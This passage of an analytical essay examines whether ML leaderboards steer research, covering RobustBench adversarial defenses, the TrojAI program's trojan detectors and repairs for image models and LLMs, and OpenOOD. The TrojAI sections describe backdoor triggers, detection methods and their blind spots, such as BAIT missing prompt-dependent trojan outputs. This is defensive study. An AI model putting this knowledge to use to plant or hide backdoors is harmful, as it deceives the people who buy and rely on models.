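Every year's leader uses adversarial training. All ten entries in the README's overall top ten also depend on it. Six are adversarially trained networks, two apply a small modification called MeanSparse to such a network after training, and two mix the outputs of an adversarially trained network with those of an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes all 98 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models it took from RobustBench as adversarially trained, though it uses the label loosely enough to include the mixtures.

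Much of the progress came from more data and larger networks. In 2020, one team's WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.87 percent when trained with extra images and 57.14 percent without them. The team's smaller WideResNet-28-10, also trained with extra images, scored 62.76 percent. The extra data added almost nine points and the larger network about three. Later teams turned to images from generative models, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. Judging by its depth and width, the 2024 leader has roughly nine or ten times as many parameters as the 2019 leader.

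Training methods improved too. The best WideResNet-28-10 in the README now reaches 67.73 percent, about eight points more than a network of the same size reached in 2019. Still, nearly all of this work refined adversarial training. That fits Koch and Peterson's account of researchers making small changes to whatever holds the record, but we would see the same thing if adversarial training were simply the approach that worked.

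The ranking of the top entries depends on which attacks are counted. Bunzel ranks the best MeanSparse network first, with 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while the README ranks it second, with 73.10 percent. The README probably uses the lowest accuracy found under any attack, as it does for the 2021 leader. If so, AutoAttack overestimated a top entry's accuracy by about two points, even though the entry satisfied the rules.

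Ranking by robust accuracy also leaves out the accuracy that robust models lose on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65 percent on unaltered images, against 99.50 percent for the best ordinary classifier. One of the mixtures scores 95.19 percent on unaltered images but ranks sixth because its robust accuracy is 69.71 percent. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer it to the top-ranked model.

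### Defenses that optimize at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) was the most direct test of a family of defenses that RobustBench had excluded. It retested nine defenses that adapt to each image as it arrives, some by purifying the image and others by adjusting the network. Croce and his co-author Matthias Hein were also RobustBench organizers, and they and their colleagues wrote that the benchmark's restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models".

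They designed an attack to suit each defense, measured the underlying network without the defense, and recorded how much longer each image took to classify:

| What the defense does | Reported | Retested | Network alone | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a neural differential equation layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's activations* | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
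| Perturbs the image against all labels at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises the network's confidence in its first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purifies with a self-supervised objective | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purifies with a jointly trained helper network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purifies until a detector sees no attack | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purifies by comparing altered views of the image | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
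| Purifies with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

*At a smaller attack limit, 2/255.

The defenses in all nine papers were less robust than reported. Four of them made a robust network slightly worse, and one made no difference. The defense that raises the network's confidence only hid the gradient. It could not have helped even in theory, because strengthening a classifier's first guess doesn't change the guess.

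The generative model is the exception. It raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network with no robustness to 33.7 percent, so purification does help. But adversarial training had already reached close to twice that, and it adds nothing to the time needed to classify an image.

Sven Gowal, another author of the study, had also led the team behind the top RobustBench entry of 2020, so readers might suspect the testers of favoring adversarial training. Such bias matters less here than in most comparisons, because anyone can check whether an image found by an attack fools the defense. Bias could make the testers try harder against a rival method, but the examples they find are still valid. Lee and Kim also tested the defense based on differential equations and found, like Croce, Gowal and colleagues, that it weakened the network it was added to.

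The most effective attack differed across defenses, which supports the original claim that no standard test would be enough. Croce, Gowal and colleagues nevertheless called test-time defenses promising and published recommendations for testing them properly.

### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure, from 2022, was the most serious challenger. It adds random noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually turning noise into a picture. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. However, the random noise breaks the determinism rule, and the dozens of denoising steps mean that gradients take a great deal of computation.

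DiffPure's reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64 percent. That would have put it first on RobustBench in 2022, four points ahead of the best adversarially trained network, and kept it there until 2023.

Later tests gave much lower figures. The attacker's main difficulty is memory, because an exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step. DiffPure's developers had used a numerical method that avoids this problem but gives poor gradients. With gradients from a shorter version of the process, Lee and Kim got 46.84 percent on a sample of 512 images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* used exact gradients and got 55.96 percent. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate of 45.83 percent. The estimates differ by ten points, so none is definitive, but all are below the 59.53 percent that adversarial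 training had reached in 2019.

A related defense, GDMP, fell further, from a reported 90.10 percent to 40.97 percent in the test with exact gradients and 24.06 percent in Lee and Kim's test.

Researchers kept working on purification despite these weaknesses. Lee and Kim proposed their own improved version in the same paper that exposed them. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient, built a stronger one, and presented a new purification method. It described reliable evaluation as resource-intensive but worthwhile.

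*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) presents another purification method and compares it with earlier defenses using AutoAttack in the settings listed on RobustBench. It reports an improvement of 1.67 points over the second-best method on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10. So RobustBench's choice of attack has influenced how people test purification, even though its rules have kept most purification methods off the leaderboard. This influence is unfortunate because AutoAttack can badly overestimate how robust purification defenses are.

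### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein tested randomized defenses when they introduced AutoAttack, months before RobustBench opened. Of the six randomized models they tested at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, the best kept 45.56 percent accuracy under attack, and the other five kept between 6 and 27 percent. The RobustBench organizers therefore had some evidence that randomized defenses were weak when they excluded them.

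Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tried to explain the weakness in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). Earlier researchers had broken five randomized defenses by averaging gradients over many random draws, and Gao's team attacked the same five without averaging. With more steps or a different step size, the ordinary attack succeeded on 96 to 100 percent of images. Against one defense, it needed 200 gradient computations, while the earlier attack had used 30,000.

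This finding weakens one argument for the determinism rule. The organizers had worried that randomness would make standard attacks unreliable, but a well-tuned standard attack was enough for these five defenses. However, the defenses also turned out to be even weaker than people had thought, so the leaderboard lost little by leaving them out.

More randomness does make attacks harder, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. Developers recover the accuracy by training the network on randomized images, and Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection. They show it with a toy problem. Two classes of numbers follow normal distributions with variance 1, centered on −1 and +1, and the classifier guesses the class from the sign. If the attacker can shift a number by ε, the share of correct answers that survive is

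Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to every input. With ε = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, their formulas give the following results:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
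| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The noise raises the share of correct answers that survive attack, which looks like robustness. This gain shrinks as the classifier adjusts to the noise, and a majority vote returns all the values to their starting levels. The last column, robust accuracy as RobustBench defines it, never rises above the undefended classifier's.

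Real networks behaved similarly. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defense that applies several random transformations to each image, with up to six transformations instead of its usual 25. Once they had trained the network on transformed images, attacks succeeded almost every time. They see some use for such defenses against an attacker who can query the classifier only a few times, but RobustBench's threat model excludes that benefit because it assumes the attacker knows everything.

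### Certified smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* uses randomness for a different purpose. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the vote is clear enough, a statistical argument proves that no change below a certain size could alter the result. This produces a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack produces an upper bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

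When the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are close, we know the true value almost exactly. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the most robust network was one trained to have provable guarantees without random smoothing. Its makers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32 percent, and AutoAttack showed it was at most 93.96 percent.

Results on CIFAR-10 were less favorable. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defenses, including smoothing, were not yet competitive with adversarial training at large attack limits. The RobustBench organizers decided to report only upper bounds on robust accuracy because, they wrote, certified lower bounds often fall far below the true value. A certified score would therefore look worse than an attack score even if the two classifiers were equally robust.

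The main argument for the rules is that a defense that merely confuses an attack looks strong until somebody finds a better attack. This does not apply to smoothing, because no attack can overturn a valid proof. In their README, the organizers describe the excluded defenses as mostly ineffective but make an exception for those with provable guarantees, and they welcome verified models that follow the rules. The determinism rule still excludes smoothing because it is randomized, and the organizers refer readers who want verified robustness to other papers.

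### Merit or steering?

Of the three checks for steering, timing is the least favorable to the theory. Adversarial training already led before RobustBench existed. In March 2020, Croce and Hein found that the most robust defenses were variations of it, and called it one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. RobustBench could still have prolonged that lead, but we can't determine that from the leaderboard's history, because it leaves out the methods we would need to count.

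Comparing RobustBench with an earlier leaderboard, RobustML, doesn't help much either. RobustML accepted defenses of any design and relied on volunteers to attack them. Too few did, according to the RobustBench organizers, and the site never became a comprehensive ranking.

Exclusion from the leaderboard evidently did not stop people from building test-time defenses or reviewers from accepting them. Eight of the nine defenses in the 2022 study date from 2021 or 2022, after RobustBench opened, and six of the nine appeared at major conferences. New purification methods were still appearing in 2024 and 2025. The rules may have reduced their number, but the strong version of the theory, that researchers abandon whatever the leaderboard won't list, is wrong here.

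The retests support the organizers' judgment about merit, at least for randomized and test-time defenses. These defenses did worse than adversarial training when tested with attacks suited to their design, and the 2022 study also counted their computation fairly. DiffPure used powerful diffusion models and still fell short of a result from 2019. Adversarial training had received far more development, including years of larger networks and more data. Purification might have improved with the same investment, since it did give an ordinary network some real robustness.

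The rules are hardest to defend in the case of smoothing. The organizers had good reason not to mix certified and attack scores in one column, but they could have listed certified scores separately, as Croce and Hein had listed randomized defenses in their own paper a few months earlier.

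## Leaderboard history: finding trojans in trained models

An organization that buys a trained model can't easily tell whether somebody has planted a trojan in it. Ordinary tests almost always miss it because they are unlikely to contain the *trigger*, the attacker's secret signal. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program to develop trojan detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the program's final account of what it tried and how well it worked.

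IARPA paid four teams of university and company researchers to build detectors. NIST ran the harness and a public leaderboard, which outsiders could also enter. By the end of 2024, NIST had run more than 20 rounds of detection and two of repair. The evaluators trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with trojans. The first models classified traffic signs, and a typical trigger was a colored polygon on the sign. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models.

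RobustBench turns defenses away by written rule. TrojAI had no rule against any design of detector, but its running conditions still ruled some out.

### How a detector reached the leaderboard

A team couldn't simply send NIST its answers. It had to send the detector itself, which then ran unattended on models that the team had never seen:

1. The team packs the detector and all the software it needs into a Singularity container, a single file that runs the same way on different computers, and shares it with NIST through Google Drive.
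2. The harness looks for new files about every ten minutes. It copies the container to a virtual machine with one graphics processor, ten processor cores and 128 GB of memory, and cuts the network connection.
3. It starts the container once for every model in a secret test set.
4. For each model, the container writes one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the model has a trojan. If it writes nothing, for instance because time ran out, the harness records 0.5.
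5. The harness computes the score and updates the leaderboard.

NIST's *Submission* page lists the inputs. In the first four rounds, the container received the model, an empty folder for temporary files, and a few clean images of each class. From round 9 it also needed a *configure mode*, in which it judged nothing and instead adjusted its settings to a new folder of training models. In short:

detect(model, clean examples) → probability

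configure(training models) → settings

An official entry had to do both, so that other people could still use the detector after the program ended. This took substantial work, because researchers usually write code expecting to watch it run themselves.

Entrants also spent effort on the metric. NIST at first ranked detectors by *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345 or lower. Suppose a detector is right about 95 models out of 100. If it always assigns 0.99 to its chosen answer, it scores 0.24 and passes. If it uses 0.999 instead, the larger penalty for its five mistakes raises its score to 0.346, and it just fails.

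Reese and colleagues write that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to clip the extreme ones. NIST later switched to the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. The original metric had therefore influenced some of the teams' work, but it mostly affected the probabilities their detectors output rather than how the detectors found trojans.

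### What the sealed machine left out

| What TrojAI excluded | Reason | Would a buyer face the same limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data for poisoned examples | The buyer receives only the finished model | Usually |
| Human inspection of a model's behavior | IARPA wanted an automated tool, and people might learn the secret answers | No |
| Detectors that call a remote service | Security of government computers and of the test set | Sometimes |
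| Detectors that need days of computation | Many test models share a few machines | Rarely |

Only the exclusion of training data follows directly from the threat model, in which a buyer checks a model built by an outside supplier. For this reason, IARPA initially left data screening out of the program's scope, though the teams later explored it a little. In round 10, the harness supplied the clean data into which the evaluators had inserted their triggers, and many buyers would not have such data.

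Reese and colleagues also justify the ban on human inspection by the threat model, but this is less convincing. A buyer who doesn't trust a supplier can still pay an analyst to study the model. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep the test fair. If NIST had handed out the test models, a team could have solved the hard cases by hand and presented the results as a detector's output. A separate contest, the *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), ran this risk because its entrants uploaded predictions instead of code and could use whatever computers, services and people they liked.

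The network ban was for engineering and security reasons. NIST was running strangers' code on government machines, and a container with an internet connection could have copied the secret models. An intelligence agency might also refuse to send a model to a company's server, but the final report doesn't give that as a reason.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested a remotely hosted LLM judge, which the network ban excludes, on small fine-tuned models. A script compared each model's weights with those of its trusted original and produced a one-page list of the words that the change affected most. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, read the page and flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. An open-weight model running on a local computer, the only kind of judge that a sealed container could have held, flagged none of the 47.

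A short rule-based script that read the same page as the judge also caught 40 of the 47, with 26 false alarms, and Bulut found no statistically significant difference between the two across all the comparisons. The script would run in TrojAI's container without trouble, so these results don't show that the network ban hides a better detector. The judge also caught none of 48 trojans that came as adapters, small sets of weights added to a model. For most of TrojAI's history, no language model could plausibly have done this job, so the ban probably did the program little harm at the time.

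### Searching backwards for the trigger

Two families of detectors did well under these conditions. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from a model to the input that would set off its trojan. The method that started the family is Neural Cleanse, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes in three steps:

1. Pick one class, and search for the smallest change that makes the model assign images of every other class to it.
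2. Repeat this for each class.
3. Check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others. If so, that change is probably the trigger.

The search works because a trojan is a shortcut. Getting a model to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign should require changing much of the image, unless the model has learned that a small red polygon is enough.

In an invented example, the smallest changes for five classes have sizes 100, 110, 95, 105 and 20. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 0, 10, 5, 5 and 80, which have a median of 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this second median by the constant 1.4826 to get a typical distance of 7.4. The class with size 20 is therefore about 11 typical distances from the median (80/7.4), while the class with size 110 is 1.3 away.

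This method needs a model and a few clean images, which TrojAI supplied from the first round, but no labeled examples of trojaned models. Its main problem is scanning time, which *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out grows with the number of classes. A team at Purdue University responded with K-Arm, which keeps switching to the class whose candidate trigger is small or shrinking fast. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods.

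Object detection made the problem much worse, because each image contains many boxes that a trigger might affect. According to the Purdue team, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in round 10, but NIST allowed ten minutes. The team built ODSCAN, a scanner that finishes in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early.

This is the best evidence in TrojAI that a running condition affected the design of a method. The limit of ten minutes per model reflects the needs of a harness more than those of a buyer. Somebody checking one model for a military system could easily wait 50 hours. But round 10 had 144 test models, so at that speed a single submission would have occupied one machine for 300 days. The limit cut this to at most one day.

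ODSCAN was more accurate as well as faster. Over two rounds, its detection accuracy averaged 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six older scanners that the team adapted to the task. The time limit may have pushed the team toward a better method.

Language models needed a different search method because an optimizer can darken a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but it can't change one word slightly into another. Purdue's PICCOLO therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which an optimizer can adjust gradually. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a further difficulty, which is that some words legitimately push a model toward an answer. For example, a search for a trigger that makes reviews look positive may return "magnificent", which has that effect even in a model without a trojan.

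BAIT, the Purdue method that won the LLM rounds, searches for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the model's answer to a range of ordinary prompts. Normally the rest of the answer depends on the prompt. If the model gives the same continuation whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that sequence as the attacker's target and flags the model. BAIT would presumably miss a trojan whose output varies with the prompt.

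### Learning from labeled models

*Weight analysis* checks whether a model's weights look more like those of trojaned models or those of clean ones, without running the model. A typical detector computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, and gives them to a classifier trained on labeled models. This is fast, and one such detector classified all the models it was given in round 12 in about ten minutes.

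A simpler version uses the weights themselves. It writes a model's weights as one long list T and computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·T + b)))

where p is the probability of a trojan, and w and b are numbers learned from the training models. Because T can have millions of entries, the method first picks the 25 layers' weight tables that best separate trojaned from clean models, and then the 1,000 best single weights within them.

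A given position in T may not mean the same thing in two models. Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network doesn't change the network's output, and networks that start from different random weights end up with different orders. Sorting the values in each table removes this mismatch but also discards their positions. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit classifiers that had started from random weights. It lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design in round 11, whose models came from a shared starting point.

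How the evaluators made test models affected which family of detectors looked good. They trained models from random weights where they could, partly to make the rounds harder. When they fine-tuned copies of one public model, a detector could subtract the original weights and look only at the changes, which made weight analysis much easier. Both kinds of model fit TrojAI's interface equally well, and the evaluators chose between them based on what they wanted to focus on.

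### From 1,000 training models to 12

Weight analysis also depends on how many labeled models the harness supplies. The first round in 2020 came with 1,000 training models, and one in March 2021 came with 1,656. The April 2021 round had 48. Between May 2021 and November 2023 every round had between 120 and 288, and the LLM pretraining round of April 2024 had 12. Reese and colleagues say the program reduced the numbers to encourage detectors that would work in realistic situations with little data.

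The method that selects single weights can select a weight that separates trojaned models from clean ones only by luck. If six of 12 training models have trojans, there are 924 ways to choose which six. For a weight unrelated to the trojans, two of these choices give the trojaned models either the six highest or the six lowest values. The probability that such a weight separates the groups perfectly is therefore 2/924, or about 0.2 percent.

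That chance is small, but the language models in the 2024 round had about 7 billion weights, so around 15 million of them would separate the training models perfectly by luck. A method that keeps the best 1,000 weights cannot distinguish any that are related to a trojan from those that are not. Choosing the best tables first doesn't help enough, because a single table with 17 million weights would still contain about 36,000 that separate the models by luck.

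Increasing the number of training models from 12 to 40, half of them trojaned, reduces the expected number of weights that separate clean from trojaned models perfectly by chance from 15 million to 0.1. With 1,000 training models, the expected number is practically zero. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the original paper on the method, focused on rounds with at least 40 training models for each network design. A classifier that uses a few hundred summary statistics has a milder form of the same problem, since about one irrelevant statistic in 460 will separate 12 models perfectly.

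Having fewer models to train on also hurts trigger inversion, though less. TopoTrigger, a method from the research institute SRI, first searches for triggers and then uses a trained classifier to predict whether they are genuine. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of training models. If that trend held over the whole range, which nobody has shown, going from 1,000 models to 12 would lower accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

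Larger model size, as well as the smaller training sets, could explain why weight analysis struggled with LLMs. Reese and colleagues report that detection became less accurate as models grew, even on the same data. The models grew and the training sets shrank over the same years, so the two effects can't be separated using the program's history.

### The two families, round by round

The table gives the best AUC in the final report for each family. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds in order.

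| Round | Task | Training models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Jun 2020 | Images | 1,000 | 0.91 | – |
| 2, Aug 2020 | Images | 1,104 | 0.91 | – |
| 3, Dec 2020 | Images | 1,008 | 0.92 | – |
| 4, Feb 2021 | Images | 1,007 | 0.93 | – |
| 5, Mar 2021 | Text sentiment | 1,656 | 0.95 | – |
| 6, Apr 2021 | Text sentiment | 48 | 0.94 | – |
| 7, May 2021 | Names in text | 192 | 0.92 | – |
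| 8, Sep 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 0.92 | – |
| 9, Jan 2022 | Three text tasks | 210 | 0.92 | – |
| 10, Aug 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, Sep 2022 | Images | 288 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 12, Dec 2022 | PDF malware | 120 | – | 0.99 |
| 13, Feb 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14, Jul 2023 | Game agents | 238 | 1.00* | 1.00 |
| 15, Aug 2023 | Question answering | 120 | – | 0.97 |
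| 16, Aug 2023 | Game agents | 222 | 1.00* | 0.95 |
| 17, Nov 2023 | Android malware | 120 | 0.99* | 0.99 |
| 18, Feb 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | 0.71* | 0.72 |
| 19, Apr 2024 | LLMs | 12 | 1.00 | – |

The final report groups these SRI results with trigger inversion but describes no trigger search for these tasks. SRI measured how strongly a game agent's choices depended on each part of its input.

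Without the doubtful scores, weight analysis and trigger inversion can be compared in only three rounds. They tie in round 10, weight analysis wins round 11, and trigger inversion wins round 13. Rounds 10 and 13 both tested object detection, and the Purdue team has a reasonable explanation for their different results. Round 10 used two network designs and one dataset, which suits a classifier trained on similar models, while round 13 used more varied designs and data.

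The leaderboard history doesn't fit the simple idea that a harness that supplies labeled models leads teams to build detectors that learn from them. Trigger inversion scored well throughout the first five rounds, when training models were most plentiful. The weight-analysis scores begin later, when teams had far fewer training models. Some teams may have tried weight analysis earlier and done badly, since the early image models started from random weights.

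Trigger inversion still scored well when the training set shrank from 1,656 models to 48 in the spring of 2021, with the best AUC falling from 0.95 to 0.94 on the same type of task. This supports the view that this family of methods survived on merit, because it depended less on what the harness supplied.

The perfect scores in the LLM round are unlikely to be luck, even though the test set contained only 12 models. If half had trojans, a detector that guessed would have ranked them all correctly only once in 924 attempts. The scores still call for some caution, because all the models came from Llama 2 and their triggers and target outputs were random sentences. BAIT also did well on a more varied collection of 153 models, for which *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for older methods.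 Reese and colleagues nevertheless call trojans in LLMs an unsolved problem, since an attacker can use a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

A high score in one round often did not predict a high score in another. When the evaluators ran the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on each other's models, one team's round 3 entries did well on the round 3 models but poorly on those from rounds 2 and 4. A second team's entries became more general from round to round, though their results were uneven. Detectors usually scored better on the public training models than on the secret test models. But they did about as well on a reserve set of models as on the test set, so teams had not learned the test set through repeated submissions. NIST warns on its *Results* page that the scores don't measure a detector's general quality.

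### A different interface for repair

In 2024 NIST added two rounds in which methods had to disable a trojan instead of detecting it. A method received a model and returned a repaired version, and it could also add code that screened or altered inputs while the model was in use. Detection rounds could not test such code, because a detector had to assess the model before anyone used it.

NIST scored repairs by *fidelity*, which is the share of the trojan's success rate that the repair removed multiplied by the share of the model's accuracy that it kept. If a repair cuts the success rate from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

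On image models, the methods that the new interface allowed did better than changing the weights. SRI built a network that compares the model's activations on a new input with those on 300 reference images. Rejecting suspicious inputs gave a fidelity of 0.79 and correcting the activations gave at least 0.94, while removing some of the model's weights gave 0.52. Correcting the activations is a system-level defense that could not have entered a detection round.

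IARPA extended the program in 2022 specifically to include repair, and the teams were under contract to work on it. The new interface and the new methods both followed from that decision, although their order also seems to fit the theory of steering, which predicts that new methods appear after the interface changes.

A suitable interface also didn't guarantee good results. In a published ranking from the LLM repair round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked on its repaired models 66 percent of the time. An entry with the same name as NIST's example code came third out of seven.

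### Paid teams and outsiders

TrojAI's main teams had contracts, which gave them a more direct reason than publication to build what they did. IARPA had announced the program in 2019, before any round took place, and had chosen to focus on inspecting finished models. Contracts can steer research as harnesses can, and here the harness mostly implemented IARPA's decision.

Trigger inversion did not originate with the harness either. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists three such methods from 2019, including Neural Cleanse. TrojAI's teams made the approach faster and extended it to text and object detection. They might have done some of this without the harness, but they probably wouldn't have designed for a ten-minute limit.

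Outsiders would provide a better test, because nobody paid them to accept TrojAI's conditions, but there is little evidence from them. Reese and colleagues write that they engaged with the research community less than they had hoped. The work of packaging a detector may have deterred researchers, or they may have had little interest in the problem.

The program's datasets spread more easily than its harness did. NIST publishes a round's test models when the round ends, and anyone can then run a detector on them without a container. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced the release of the first round's models. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses TrojAI's models as a benchmark and reports accuracy and average scanning time. Researchers who want to try a remote judge, a human analyst or a 50-hour search can use the same files.

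## Leaderboard history: detecting unfamiliar inputs

OpenOOD is a harness and public leaderboard for out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that differ from a model's training data. It has no written rule against any kind of detector, and entrants run the tests on their own computers rather than on a sealed machine like TrojAI's. But some detectors take far less work to enter than others, so OpenOOD's history gives some idea of whether that difference alone can affect which detectors researchers build.

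The easiest detector to submit to a leaderboard is a *post-hoc score*, a number computed from the outputs or internal activations of an already trained model. *Training-based* detectors instead change how the model learns, so that it reacts differently to unfamiliar inputs.

### A score and a threshold

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, define a detector for an image x and a classifier f, which sorts images into known categories:

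S(x; f) ≥ λ → unfamiliar

S(x; f) < λ → familiar

S is a score that should be higher for stranger images, and λ is a threshold that depends on the use.

One of the simplest scores, from 2017, uses the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. For example, a classifier might be trained to recognize cats, dogs and horses. For a photo of a dog, its raw outputs for the three classes are 1, 5 and 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each output and divides by the total, so the dog class gets 148.4/152.1, or 0.98. For a photo of a teapot, the raw outputs are 1.5, 2 and 0.5, and the top probability is 7.4/13.5, or 0.55. If S is 1 minus the top probability, the dog photo scores 0.02 and the teapot photo 0.45. A threshold of 0.3 passes the dog and flags the teapot.

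Suppose a photo of a chair gives −3, 1 and −4. Each output is four lower than the dog's, so the probabilities are the same and the detector accepts the chair as familiar. A later score, the maximum logit, uses the largest raw output instead. This output is 5 for the dog and 1 for the chair, so the score can separate them. Both scores need one run of the classifier and a line or two of arithmetic.

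The leaderboard's main metric is the AUC, as in TrojAI's later rounds, and guessing gives 50 percent.

### What an entry costs

The front page of the leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), shows a short script that loads a trained network, names a score and runs the whole test. The software downloads the test images, and the project supplies ordinary trained classifiers for its three smaller datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200). A publicly available classifier works for the largest, ImageNet-1K. A researcher who proposes a post-hoc score therefore only has to write the scoring function, S.

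The same script accepts retrained networks, so training-based detectors fit the interface, but their developers must train the networks first. Zhang and colleagues trained each such method three times on each of the three smaller datasets, so each method needed nine training runs before testing could start.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the report on the benchmark's first version, gives the time each method took on CIFAR-100. The median was 92 seconds for 13 post-hoc scores and just over an hour for eight training-based detectors that used no extra data. These times leave out training the ordinary classifier that the post-hoc scores rely on, which is fair if the user already has one.

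An hour is not much of a deterrent, but the time required grows quickly with the size of the dataset. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to rank its categories in a consistent order, then flag images that break the order. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, they use only the top ten and bottom ten places in the ranking. By their figures, one ImageNet-200 run takes about 117 hours of GPU time, so the three runs they averaged took nearly 15 days. A single run on ImageNet-1K with the same number of epochs would take 24 days. They tested their detector only on the three smaller datasets.

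To get onto the leaderboard, an author opens an issue on the project's GitHub page and sends a file of results. In May 2024, rmagesh148 (2024), in *CombOOD results for OpenOOD Leadboard*, submitted results from the old version of the benchmark. A maintainer asked for a rerun and guessed that this would take little extra effort, "since CombOOD is post-hoc, right?" Three weeks later the team was still asking how to obtain one dataset and prepare the images. Even an easy entry takes some work, and a team with a training-based method might also have had to retrain its networks.

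Other software makes the same kind of detector convenient. The Detectors library also expects a function that takes a trained model and an input and returns scores. PyTorch-OOD's example script *OpenOOD v1.5* runs many detectors on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test but omits those that need extra software or their own trained weights.

OpenOOD leaves out detectors that use a generative model, which learns what familiar images look like without sorting them into categories. These detectors have no classifier f, so they don't fit the interface. Zhang and colleagues say they excluded them partly because integrating them would take extra work, but add that these methods are generally less competitive and have not been shown to work at the scale of ImageNet.

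### What the comparisons found

Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods in 2022 and concluded that post-hoc scores generally outperform methods that require training. This was true of typical methods, but the best training-based method sometimes beat the best post-hoc score. On CIFAR-10, the best training-based detector without extra data reached an AUC of 92.5 percent on unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones ("near" images), compared with 90.5 percent for the best post-hoc score. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once and lacked the computing power to run training-based methods on ImageNet.

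They also concluded that extra data "seems not necessary", referring to methods such as *outlier exposure*, which trains the classifier to be unsure about images from other categories. Outlier exposure scored 76.4 percent on near images for CIFAR-10, well below the 86.9 percent of plain MSP. A year later, in version 1.5, outlier exposure came first with 94.8 percent, while MSP scored 88.0 percent.

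The method was the same, but the collection of extra images had changed. The first version's collection included some of the familiar categories, which version 1.5 removed. The training may have gone wrong in other ways too, because outlier exposure had also cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 51.4 percent, compared with 76.8 percent in the later test. Some post-hoc scores also changed a lot between versions, but in the outlier exposure case a porting problem had made a whole category of methods look useless.

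Version 1.5 covers 40 methods: 20 post-hoc scores, 10 training-based detectors that use no extra data, 4 that do, and 6 data augmentation methods, which alter the training images. The table shows the best AUC on near images for each of the first three groups.

| Familiar images | Post-hoc | Training-based | Training-based with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
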